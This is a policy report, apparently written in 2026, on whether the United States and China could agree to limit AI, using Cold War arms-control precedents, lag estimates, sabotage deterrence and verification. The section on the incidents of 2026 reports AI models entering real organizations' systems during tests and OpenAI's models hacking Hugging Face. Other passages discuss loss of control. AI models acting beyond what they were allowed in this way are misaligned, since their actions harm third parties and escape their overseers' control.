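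Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They bear on China because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on general ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a comparison on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own hacking tests for UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

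| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and closed models, December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking: best open-weight model and closed models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
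| Hacking: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |

Comparing scores instead of release dates makes the lead look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7%. But two models that do well on a test will have similar scores even if one came out half a year earlier. The *AI Index Report* also warns that AI is becoming too capable for the tests.

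The measured gap also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on November 4. The figure had risen to 93 by December 3 only because 29 days had passed, and it will keep rising until a better open-weight model appears. The gap depends on the choice of index as well. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had scored the model above every American one except Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, designed for comparisons over time, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched an American model from two months before.

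Chinese models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. In July, Britain's UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's previous model and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A defense official would probably care more about that result than about a general index. But the gap in hacking may also be closing, since UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

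These estimates cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The American lead could therefore be longer than any figure in the table, or shorter than the open-weight figures if Chinese companies are keeping better models closed.

### Years ahead in hardware

The lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of computing power is lower because its chips are weaker.

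The gap in production is larger still. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them this year, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. In computing power, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated about 4% for 2026, using assumptions it considered generous to Huawei. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. American export controls also keep China's chipmakers from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

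The production figure compares Nvidia with Huawei rather than the United States with China. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker. China also uses chips it didn't make. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Such rentals were generally legal when Epoch wrote, before restrictions tightened in November.

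A country with a tenth of the computing power can be only months behind because training one excellent model takes a great many chips, but far fewer than a whole country has, and a follower can save effort by copying what the leader has done. Total computing power matters more for how many experiments a country's researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once. China will therefore look like a close rival to someone who thinks power will come from having the single best model, but far behind to someone who thinks it will come from running millions of copies.

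So China does have something to give up, because a competitor seven months behind can build nearly everything the leader can, including whatever the leader fears. The case for bargaining is weaker on hardware, because export controls already hold back China's chip production without requiring the United States to give up any computing power of its own.

### What the lead might be worth

An illustrative calculation shows why it matters so much whether a lead can become permanent. All the numbers in it are invented.

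Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would harm both countries, and that the harm to the United States would be D. An agreement would cut the chance to 5%, so it is worth 0.05D to the United States. Suppose also that without an agreement the United States has a chance p of turning its lead into a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI, worth V. If the agreement forfeits that chance, the United States loses pV in expected value. The gain and the loss are equal when 0.05D = pV, or D = 20pV.

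If p is 0.1, the break-even point is D = 2V, so the agreement is worth signing if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the monopoly would be good. If p is 0.5, the catastrophe would have to be more than ten times as bad.

Much of the disagreement among the three camps is about which values to put into this formula. Scher and colleagues think the catastrophe could kill everyone, which makes D so large that hardly any value of p would change the answer. Dodge and Hochberg would dispute the drop from 10% to 5% because they expect China to cheat. If an agreement lowered the risk by only one percentage point, the break-even points would rise to 10V and 50V.

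The formula also leaves out the possibility that China wins. Suppose the agreement removed a 5% chance of a Chinese monopoly, and that such a monopoly would hurt the United States as much as an American one would help it. With p at 0.1, the break-even point would fall from 2V to V.

The probability p that the lead becomes permanent is easy to set too high, because it is much lower than the probability that the United States reaches some milestone first. A seven-month lead becomes a monopoly only if something in those seven months stops China from following. For example, the leader's AI might improve itself faster than the follower's could, or the leader might use its AI to sabotage the follower.

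V may also be smaller than it looks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an enormous AI lead would not make it safe to invade a country with nuclear weapons. He doubts that AI could find and destroy all of a prepared adversary's weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such a plan realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. A monopoly would still bring great wealth and conventional military strength, but it would not let the United States dictate terms to Beijing.

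The calculation applies mainly to a cap on training. The leader could agree to an incident channel or to notice of large training runs without losing its place, so p drops out of the calculation and the lead is not a reason to refuse either measure.

Two other effects of a lead make a bargain more attractive to the leading country. The first is that an agreement can preserve the lead, depending on what it limits. If both countries stopped adding AI chips, the United States would keep roughly the seven-to-one advantage in computing power that it has built since 2022. But under a single ceiling on the size of training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train larger models than China's.

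The second is slack, meaning that a country seven months ahead could spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. The United States would therefore give up less by entering an agreement, but it would also have less need for one, since it could take those three months without asking China for anything. An agreement becomes useful when the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts. The slack belongs to the country rather than to any one company. In the October scores that Willison reported, Anthropic's best model was five points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, which were tied. A company that stopped for three months might stay ahead of Moonshot but fall behind an American competitor, so the government would have to slow all the American companies.

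### Multiple warheads in SALT I

The United States faced a similar choice over multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It led the Soviet Union in this technology by about five years. The United States first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970 on the Minuteman III missile, which carried three warheads. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any when the SALT talks opened in late 1969.

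In the spring of 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads, that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal prohibited testing and deployment but required on-site inspection, which Moscow did not accept in those years. The Soviet proposal prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up while the Americans were barred from deploying their finished system. Washington also could not check whether Soviet factories were producing MIRVs. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, which American officials defended partly by pointing to their lead in warheads.

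The lead did not last. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them over the next two years. Its missiles were larger than American ones, and the biggest, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. By the end of the decade, many American strategists feared that Soviet warheads could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Henry Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. Washington then spent almost twenty years trying to negotiate the numbers down. A 1993 treaty, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

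The history is good evidence that a leader can overrate its lead. American officials kept a technology that gave them a temporary advantage, but the Soviet Union was better placed to exploit it once it had the technology too. The history also suggests that a ban is easiest to enforce before the follower has tested anything. However, the follower has the least reason to sign at that point, because the ban would make its inferiority permanent.

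But nobody can show that the two countries could have agreed on a MIRV ban. Moscow might have refused any version that stopped its tests, and the United States might have been unable to verify any version that allowed them. MIRVs are also only one case, and other leads lasted longer. American submarines, for example, were quieter than Soviet ones for most of the Cold War. The biggest difference from AI is that a better AI model may help researchers build a better successor, while a MIRV did not help engineers build the next one. If that effect is strong, an AI lead could grow over time instead of shrinking as the MIRV lead did.

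### Arms control for advantage

The MIRV decision is less puzzling if American negotiators wanted to keep their advantages. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian Maurer, argues that they often did. Maurer distinguishes arms control meant to get rid of weapons from arms control meant to make the balance between rivals more stable or to gain or preserve an advantage. He finds that American leaders privately judged proposals by how much each side would gain, even when they spoke of stability in public. In a May 1969 memo to President Nixon, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

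Maurer's main evidence is the negotiation of the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better missile defenses than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted twelve sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the full system any time soon and began to favor a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had approved.

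When Laird and Packard later came to think that Congress would pay for more missile defense, they changed their position again. In 1971 the Defense Department asked for four American sites for each Soviet one. The American delegation retreated to two for one, but the Soviet side insisted on equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept nothing else. The treaty still gave Laird and Packard some of what they wanted. It allowed research on new kinds of defense and some testing, and it let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The two men saw the treaty as a way to delay Soviet deployments until American technology and politics were ready.

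This record counts against the idea that a leader has no reason to bargain. Laird and Packard believed strongly in the American lead, yet they supported a limit once they could not use that lead. An administration might reason the same way if it expected public opposition or a shortage of electricity to slow American AI anyway. The record also shows that a strong rival will accept little open inequality. Some critics whom Maurer cites think arms control only ratifies the existing balance and never changes it, which should reassure a country that is ahead.

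Rivals sometimes sign unequal terms if each gains something different. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could have ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. In return, it promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan the stronger power in its own region.

A leader can also protect itself through the terms for ending an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a seven-month American lead over China and asks how a cap on training should end. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, rather than the twelve in Scher and colleagues' draft, because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. But China would see that a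 short notice period also makes it easier for the leader to sign, collect the benefits and withdraw.

### The view from behind

China has long been suspicious of limits proposed by countries with more weapons. In 1963 it denounced the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. When the Trump administration pressed Beijing to join nuclear talks in 2020, Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, which he knew it would not do.

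China's signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 is one important exception to this record. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and it hurried through a last series before signing. So China can accept a limit while it is behind if it thinks it already has enough. By that standard, it would be more willing to discuss a cap on AI after its companies had trained a model that Beijing considered sufficient, and it would have a reason to speed up during the talks.

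American behavior may deepen the suspicion. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Ifeng, mocked the three leading American laboratories for calling for a brake on advanced AI while taking turns releasing stronger models. The columnist doesn't speak for the government, but an official in Beijing could easily draw the same conclusion, that Americans propose a pause when they are ahead.

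Relaxing export controls is the obvious concession for Washington to offer, as it once offered Japan to leave bases unfortified. China badly needs advanced chips, memory and manufacturing equipment. Washington has already used the controls in trade negotiations. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets.

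That deal also showed that China has leverage. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China holds about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. A threat by either side to cut off supplies would hurt both, though probably not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

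The offer may also be worth less than it seems. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200. Tom's Hardware reported that several months passed before Chinese companies could order it, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Beijing wants its AI companies to compete, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips. Smuggling reduces the offer's value further, since China will not concede much for access it partly has already. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China.

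Washington's difficulty is that the controls help produce the lead that an agreement is supposed to protect. If it relaxed them in exchange for a cap and China later broke the cap, China would have the chips as well. If it kept them, it would be asking China to accept a limit on training on top of the hardware limit it already resents. Congress may soon make the choice harder by writing more restrictions into law, since a president would need to go back to Congress to trade them away. Nanos and colleagues describe a government that is tightening controls, with more legislation on the way.

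A narrow exchange might avoid some of this. The United States could release a fixed number of chips each year to data centers that inspectors could visit, and withhold later shipments if China broke the terms. It could not, however, withdraw a model that China had already trained.

### Evidence on whether leads last

A longer record of the gap would be the most useful evidence. Since 2023 the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months without disappearing or becoming permanent, which looks more like the MIRV case than an emerging monopoly. But the gap in ability can grow while the gap in months stays constant. If AI now improves twice as fast as it did in 2023, a seven-month lead represents twice as much progress as it did then. Estimates should therefore include what the leader can do that the follower can't, as well as the lead in months.

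The next two years will also provide a test. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. If Chinese models are still only months behind American ones by then, a lead in hardware does not bring a monopoly in models, and p in the calculation should be small. If the gap in models keeps widening as AI takes over more of the research, p should be larger. The United States would then have a stronger reason to refuse a cap, while China would have a stronger reason to want one but less to offer in return.

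## Whether the United States and China are mutually vulnerable in AI

A technological lead is worth less to a country that cannot protect itself. In the late 1960s the United States had quieter submarines and better electronics than the Soviet Union, yet neither country could have fought a nuclear war without losing most of its large cities. Both therefore gave up fairly little by limiting their nuclear weapons. If AI creates a similar mutual vulnerability, the United States would have a reason to bargain even while it is ahead.

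### What vulnerability did for nuclear arms control

Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and that a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 could still destroy 100 cities. If the attacker doubled its arsenal, perhaps only 50 would survive, but no sane government would start a war in which it would lose 50 cities, so extra weapons gave little advantage.

Missile defense could upset this balance. A system able to shoot down 100 warheads would hardly matter against an attack by all 1,000, but it could stop the 100 that survived a surprise attack. A country that built one would seem to be preparing to strike first. Its rival would add missiles until it could overwhelm the defense, and both would have spent a great deal to end up as vulnerable as before. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the two countries gave up nationwide missile defense. Each could keep two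 sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of missile silos. In 1974 they agreed to limit themselves to one site each, and the United States shut its only site in 1976, a few months after it began operating.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory behind the treaty, thought the 1972 agreements did what arms control should do by making a disarming first strike close to impossible. But American leaders may never have accepted rough parity with the Soviet Union. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) finds that they kept looking for an advantage. By 1963, President John F. Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Yet a few months earlier he had told the West German chancellor that superior forces had let the United States get its way over Cuba.

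Richard Nixon told Congress that the 1972 agreements made both countries safer. In private he shared many of his critics' doubts, and he signed because Congress opposed the new weapons he would have needed to answer the Soviet buildup. His administration then went ahead with multiple warheads and a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber, which the agreements did not stop. According to Cameron, some officials hoped that such weapons could limit the damage to the United States in a nuclear war. Others valued them mostly as symbols, because allies who doubted American strength might build their own nuclear weapons.

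To sign the ABM Treaty, American leaders only had to conclude that they could not escape mutual vulnerability at a price Congress would pay. They did not have to like it or even fully believe in it. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defenses against the missiles of smaller countries. For AI, too, much depends on whether Washington thinks it can afford to escape mutual vulnerability.

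### Four dangers compared

| Danger | Who suffers | Who causes it | Would restraint by both countries remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of AI projects | The country that runs the project | The rival government | Yes, if each drops the projects the other fears |
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | An AI system, whoever built it | Mostly, if other countries also hold back |
| Misuse by third parties | People in both countries | Terrorists and criminals | Only if dangerous models also stop spreading |
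| Sudden jump in capability | The country that falls behind | The rival government | Yes, if each can see that the other is complying |

### Sabotage as a deterrent

The proposal closest to the Cold War pattern comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country that saw a rival about to dominate it through AI would sabotage the rival's project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff, in which governments could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers. They might do so because they feared the rival's advantage or its losing control of its AI.

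Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals in AI should keep their projects open to attack, just as Washington and Moscow preserved deterrence under the ABM Treaty by agreeing to limit their missile defenses. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are already open to attack, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground and most AI laboratories have poor security.

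In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the parallel holds. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act that sensors detect in time for the victim to respond. AI improves gradually, so China would have no obvious moment to act, and it might miss a hidden project. They add that an attack could fail because the victim could rebuild a data center or move the work elsewhere. The attacker would also risk a war. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

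Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of prevention, and that their critics are judging it as retaliation. A country that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. The threat also does not have to be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to step in. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the Berkeley draft agreement, thinks it might take only days or weeks. The length of time is crucial because, as *Refining MAIM* points out, such schemes assume that outsiders can spot dangerous progress and stop it before it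 goes too far.

The weakest part of the idea is the penalty. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a think tank, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is also all it would lose if it defied the threat and was attacked, so it might as well try. Nuclear retaliation deterred attacks because the attacker would have lost far more than it could gain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defiance would still set the country back, since it would have to spend money and time protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That is probably true, but a delay is a much milder punishment than the destruction of cities.

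The United States has far more AI hardware than China, so it has more to lose from a campaign of sabotage. But it can reduce the danger by guarding its data centers better, which it would want to do anyway to keep out thieves and terrorists, whereas missile defense had no such everyday use. A president is unlikely to ask senators to leave American data centers exposed for the sake of stability, even though the ABM Treaty left American cities exposed.

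### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it pursues aims they did not intend and they can no longer stop or correct it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion makes this more likely, because people would give AI systems wide freedom to design their successors with very little supervision. They argue that even a country's allies would then have reason to worry, since the system could harm them too.

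This could happen without hostile intent, and in principle restraint would remove the danger, but its probability is hard to estimate. By 1972, governments had exploded hundreds of nuclear bombs and could measure the effects. Nobody has seen an AI system escape control on a scale that threatens a country, so governments have to rely on expert judgment. Constantin (2026) collected some of those judgments in September in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade "not unreasonable". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Other experts think it is far lower, and no experiment can yet show who is right.

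The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a partial precedent for an agreement on loss of control of AI, because fallout harmed people no matter which country had tested the bomb. But the signatories kept their bombs and could go on testing underground. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground tests. Governments could deal with loss of control while giving up as little as the signatories did only if engineers found a way to keep building more powerful AI without the danger. Each country might then adopt that method without an agreement.

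### Misuse by third parties

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon expects the worst effects of advanced AI on national security to come from terrorists and other small groups. AI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, or run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust within a society. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this, but that they would find it extremely difficult because the same abilities have so many legitimate uses.

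The superpowers once shared a fear of this kind. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials worried that many more countries would build bombs, and Moscow showed signs of the same worry. Cameron describes the compromise that followed, in which the United States quietly let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet lapse and the Soviet Union stopped pressing for a clear ban on sharing American weapons with allies. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restrained countries without the bomb and required those with it only to negotiate about disarmament. Cameron considers this typical of how Washington and Moscow used arms control, largely to contain threats to their joint dominance and less to perfect the balance between themselves.

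If AI follows that pattern, fear of terrorists would lead Washington and Beijing to restrict what others can get, not what their own laboratories can build. Even that would be awkward, because Chinese companies publish the weights of the best open models, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. China also presents itself as the country that shares AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). One member, Pakistan, warned the United Nations Security Council in September that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. Many governments made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the complaint did not prevent the treaty.

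### A sudden jump in capability

A country could also suddenly find that its rival's AI had become much more powerful than its own. This would be dangerous partly because of how the country that fell behind might react. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might feel compelled to attack first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that it would not matter whether the rival could really do so, because leaders act on what they believe.

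The contributors disagree about the remedy. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what each side has, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow and secretive one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. Both could support advance warning of large training runs, which would reduce uncertainty without requiring anyone to speed up.

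Fearon argues that no AI lead would make it safe to invade a nuclear power, which suggests a limit to this danger. He thinks even excellent missile defenses would not change that, because the invaded state could smuggle a bomb into the attacker's country. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy, and China has far more warheads. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If Fearon is right, a jump in American AI would threaten China's prosperity and influence more than its survival, so Beijing would have less reason to make large sacrifices to prevent one.

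This vulnerability is also unequal for now. China has more to fear from a surprise because the United States is ahead. The United States needs to fear one only if it doubts its own intelligence about China.

Governments could make themselves less vulnerable to surprise without a treaty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient, using measures modeled on those that let nuclear forces survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Being able to survive a shock reduces a country's need to strike first, but also its need for an agreement.

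### The incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 gave both governments evidence about these dangers. Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open AI models. According to Roytburg, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards had prevented closed American models from helping his staff defend against the attack, so the staff used an open Chinese model.

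People also used AI more often in their own attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in late November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought access from illicit resellers. On December 5 the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

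These events are good evidence that developers can lose track of what their models are doing and that criminals benefit when capable models spread, but weaker evidence that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable. OpenAI's models harmed an American company, and the United States does not need a treaty with China to stop that. The British agency said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, a level of protection that missile defense never offered against nuclear weapons.

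Anthropic and OpenAI reacted by slowing some of their work in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He evidently thought his company could deal with part of the danger alone but could not slow down for long if others did not.

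### What the two governments have said

American leaders have mostly dismissed the idea of a shared danger. On September 10, reporters asked President Trump whether he had concerns that AI could cause human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, as Constantin reported. He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win, and he put its lead over China at about a year, longer than most measurements. Later that month he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

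In early October, after the summit, Trump still rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies.

His Treasury secretary, Bessent, took a different line, saying days before the summit that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg concluded that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. The two could still be consistent, because a government can want an emergency notification system without believing that AI threatens its survival, but such a government would not accept a cap.

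Chinese leaders sound more worried. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In China's account of the talks, he told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). But Beijing gives up little by saying such things, and they make China look responsible while it asks Washington to relax controls on chips. In May, Xinhua reported, China's foreign ministry had said that the two countries should work together "to promote the development and improve the governance of AI", naming development before governance.

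Each side may also mistake the other's concern for weakness. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. An American official who saw that reaction would have a reason to stop talking about the danger, however real it was.

Nuclear arms control had a clearer foundation. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, and Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in November 2026. American and Chinese leaders have never jointly said that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. Trump said close to the opposite in September, when he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

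### Can a country avoid an accident alone?

Trump's remarks point to the main objection to treating AI as a case of mutual vulnerability. An enemy decides whether to launch a nuclear attack, so American care could not have prevented a Soviet one. But a government may believe that its own companies are competent enough to avoid an AI accident. It would then spend money on safety at home and see no reason to make concessions in exchange for China's restraint.

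Researchers at RAND argue that countries that can withstand AI incidents and recover from them could gain on their competitors, and that this advantage would grow with the severity of the incidents. A government that believed this might expect to come out of a disaster ahead of its rivals, and would invest in resilience.

To see when the objection holds, suppose that a country racing at full speed has a 5% chance of causing an AI disaster that would harm both countries, that a careful country has a 1% chance, and that the risks from the two countries are independent.

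| United States | China | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 9.75% |
| Is careful | Races | 5.95% |
| Is careful | Is careful | 1.99% |

The United States can lower the risk by almost four percentage points by being careful on its own. The risk would fall by about four more if China were careful too, which is up to Beijing. But if Chinese models were too weak to cause such a disaster, China would add nothing to the risk, and the United States could take every worthwhile precaution by itself. Neither government would need the other's restraint if an accident in either country harmed only that country's people.

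Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so if American models can cause a disaster today, Chinese models will probably be able to cause one within a year. The United States also does not fully control the risk from its own models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that racing leads governments to accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, because losing to the rival seems worse. An agreement would reduce the risk from American models as well as Chinese ones, because it would make it easier for American companies to be careful.

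The reply is persuasive for an accident that would spread across borders, such as an AI system that copied itself across the internet. But history suggests that fear of accidents leads governments to agree on warnings more readily than on limits. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Five months later, governments including those of the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated a convention that required them to tell each other about nuclear accidents that could cross a border, but they set no limit on the number or size of reactors. The incident channel announced in September 2026 follows the same pattern, and Washington has so far given little sign that it would go further.

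The strongest evidence in this dispute would be an accident that began with an AI system in one country and did serious damage in the other, despite good defenses there. If Chinese developers had break-ins like the American ones and Beijing reported them through the incident channel, American officials could no longer assume that the Chinese share of the risk was close to zero. The objection would become stronger if Anthropic and OpenAI could pause repeatedly without falling behind, because that would suggest that being careful alone has little downside. It would become weaker if they lost ground and started to hurry again.

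Officials' beliefs are harder to observe, but their decisions to give something up are better evidence than their speeches. Nixon disliked the ABM Treaty's logic but still gave up a nationwide defense that he had asked Congress to begin funding. A comparable sign in AI would be a government holding back one of its own companies' best models because of the danger to everyone, and then asking the other government to do the same.

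## Whether chips and data centers can be counted as missiles were

Some things are easier to count than others, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain how good the monitoring has to be. In their model, a country that has promised not to arm keeps its promise if the expected loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain from secretly arming. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect, but it has to be better if cheating is quick, if the gain is large, or if the forbidden weapon looks like something civilian. It also has to be better for a total ban than for a high ceiling, because ten hidden bombs matter much more if the other side has none than if it has a hundred.

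### Battleships

Neither the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nor the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which added limits on smaller warships, provided for inspections of shipyards. In 1932 the British Admiralty advised that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" to check the number of ships or the size of their guns, and American and French officials also thought battleships hard to hide. Shipyards built them in the open, where spies and reporters could see them, and the work took years. The USS North Carolina, which the United States began in 1937 after the treaty limits had lapsed, took about 41 months from keel laying to commissioning.

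Battleships also looked unlike merchant ships. They had heavy armor, large guns and more powerful engines, and shipyards built them by different methods.

Foreign governments could count ships more reliably than they could measure them. The Admiralty accepted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, and thought such an excess would not matter much. Germany later told Britain that the battleship Bismarck would displace 35,000 tons, but it displaced more than 41,000.

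The same governments discussed limits on military aircraft but failed to agree on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on the grounds that nobody could verify which production was civilian. Inspectors probably could have done so, since Allied inspectors had done something similar in Germany after the First World War. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home, partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had.

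### Missile silos

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. It wanted inspectors at missile sites and space launch sites. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. Eight years later, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers without inspectors.

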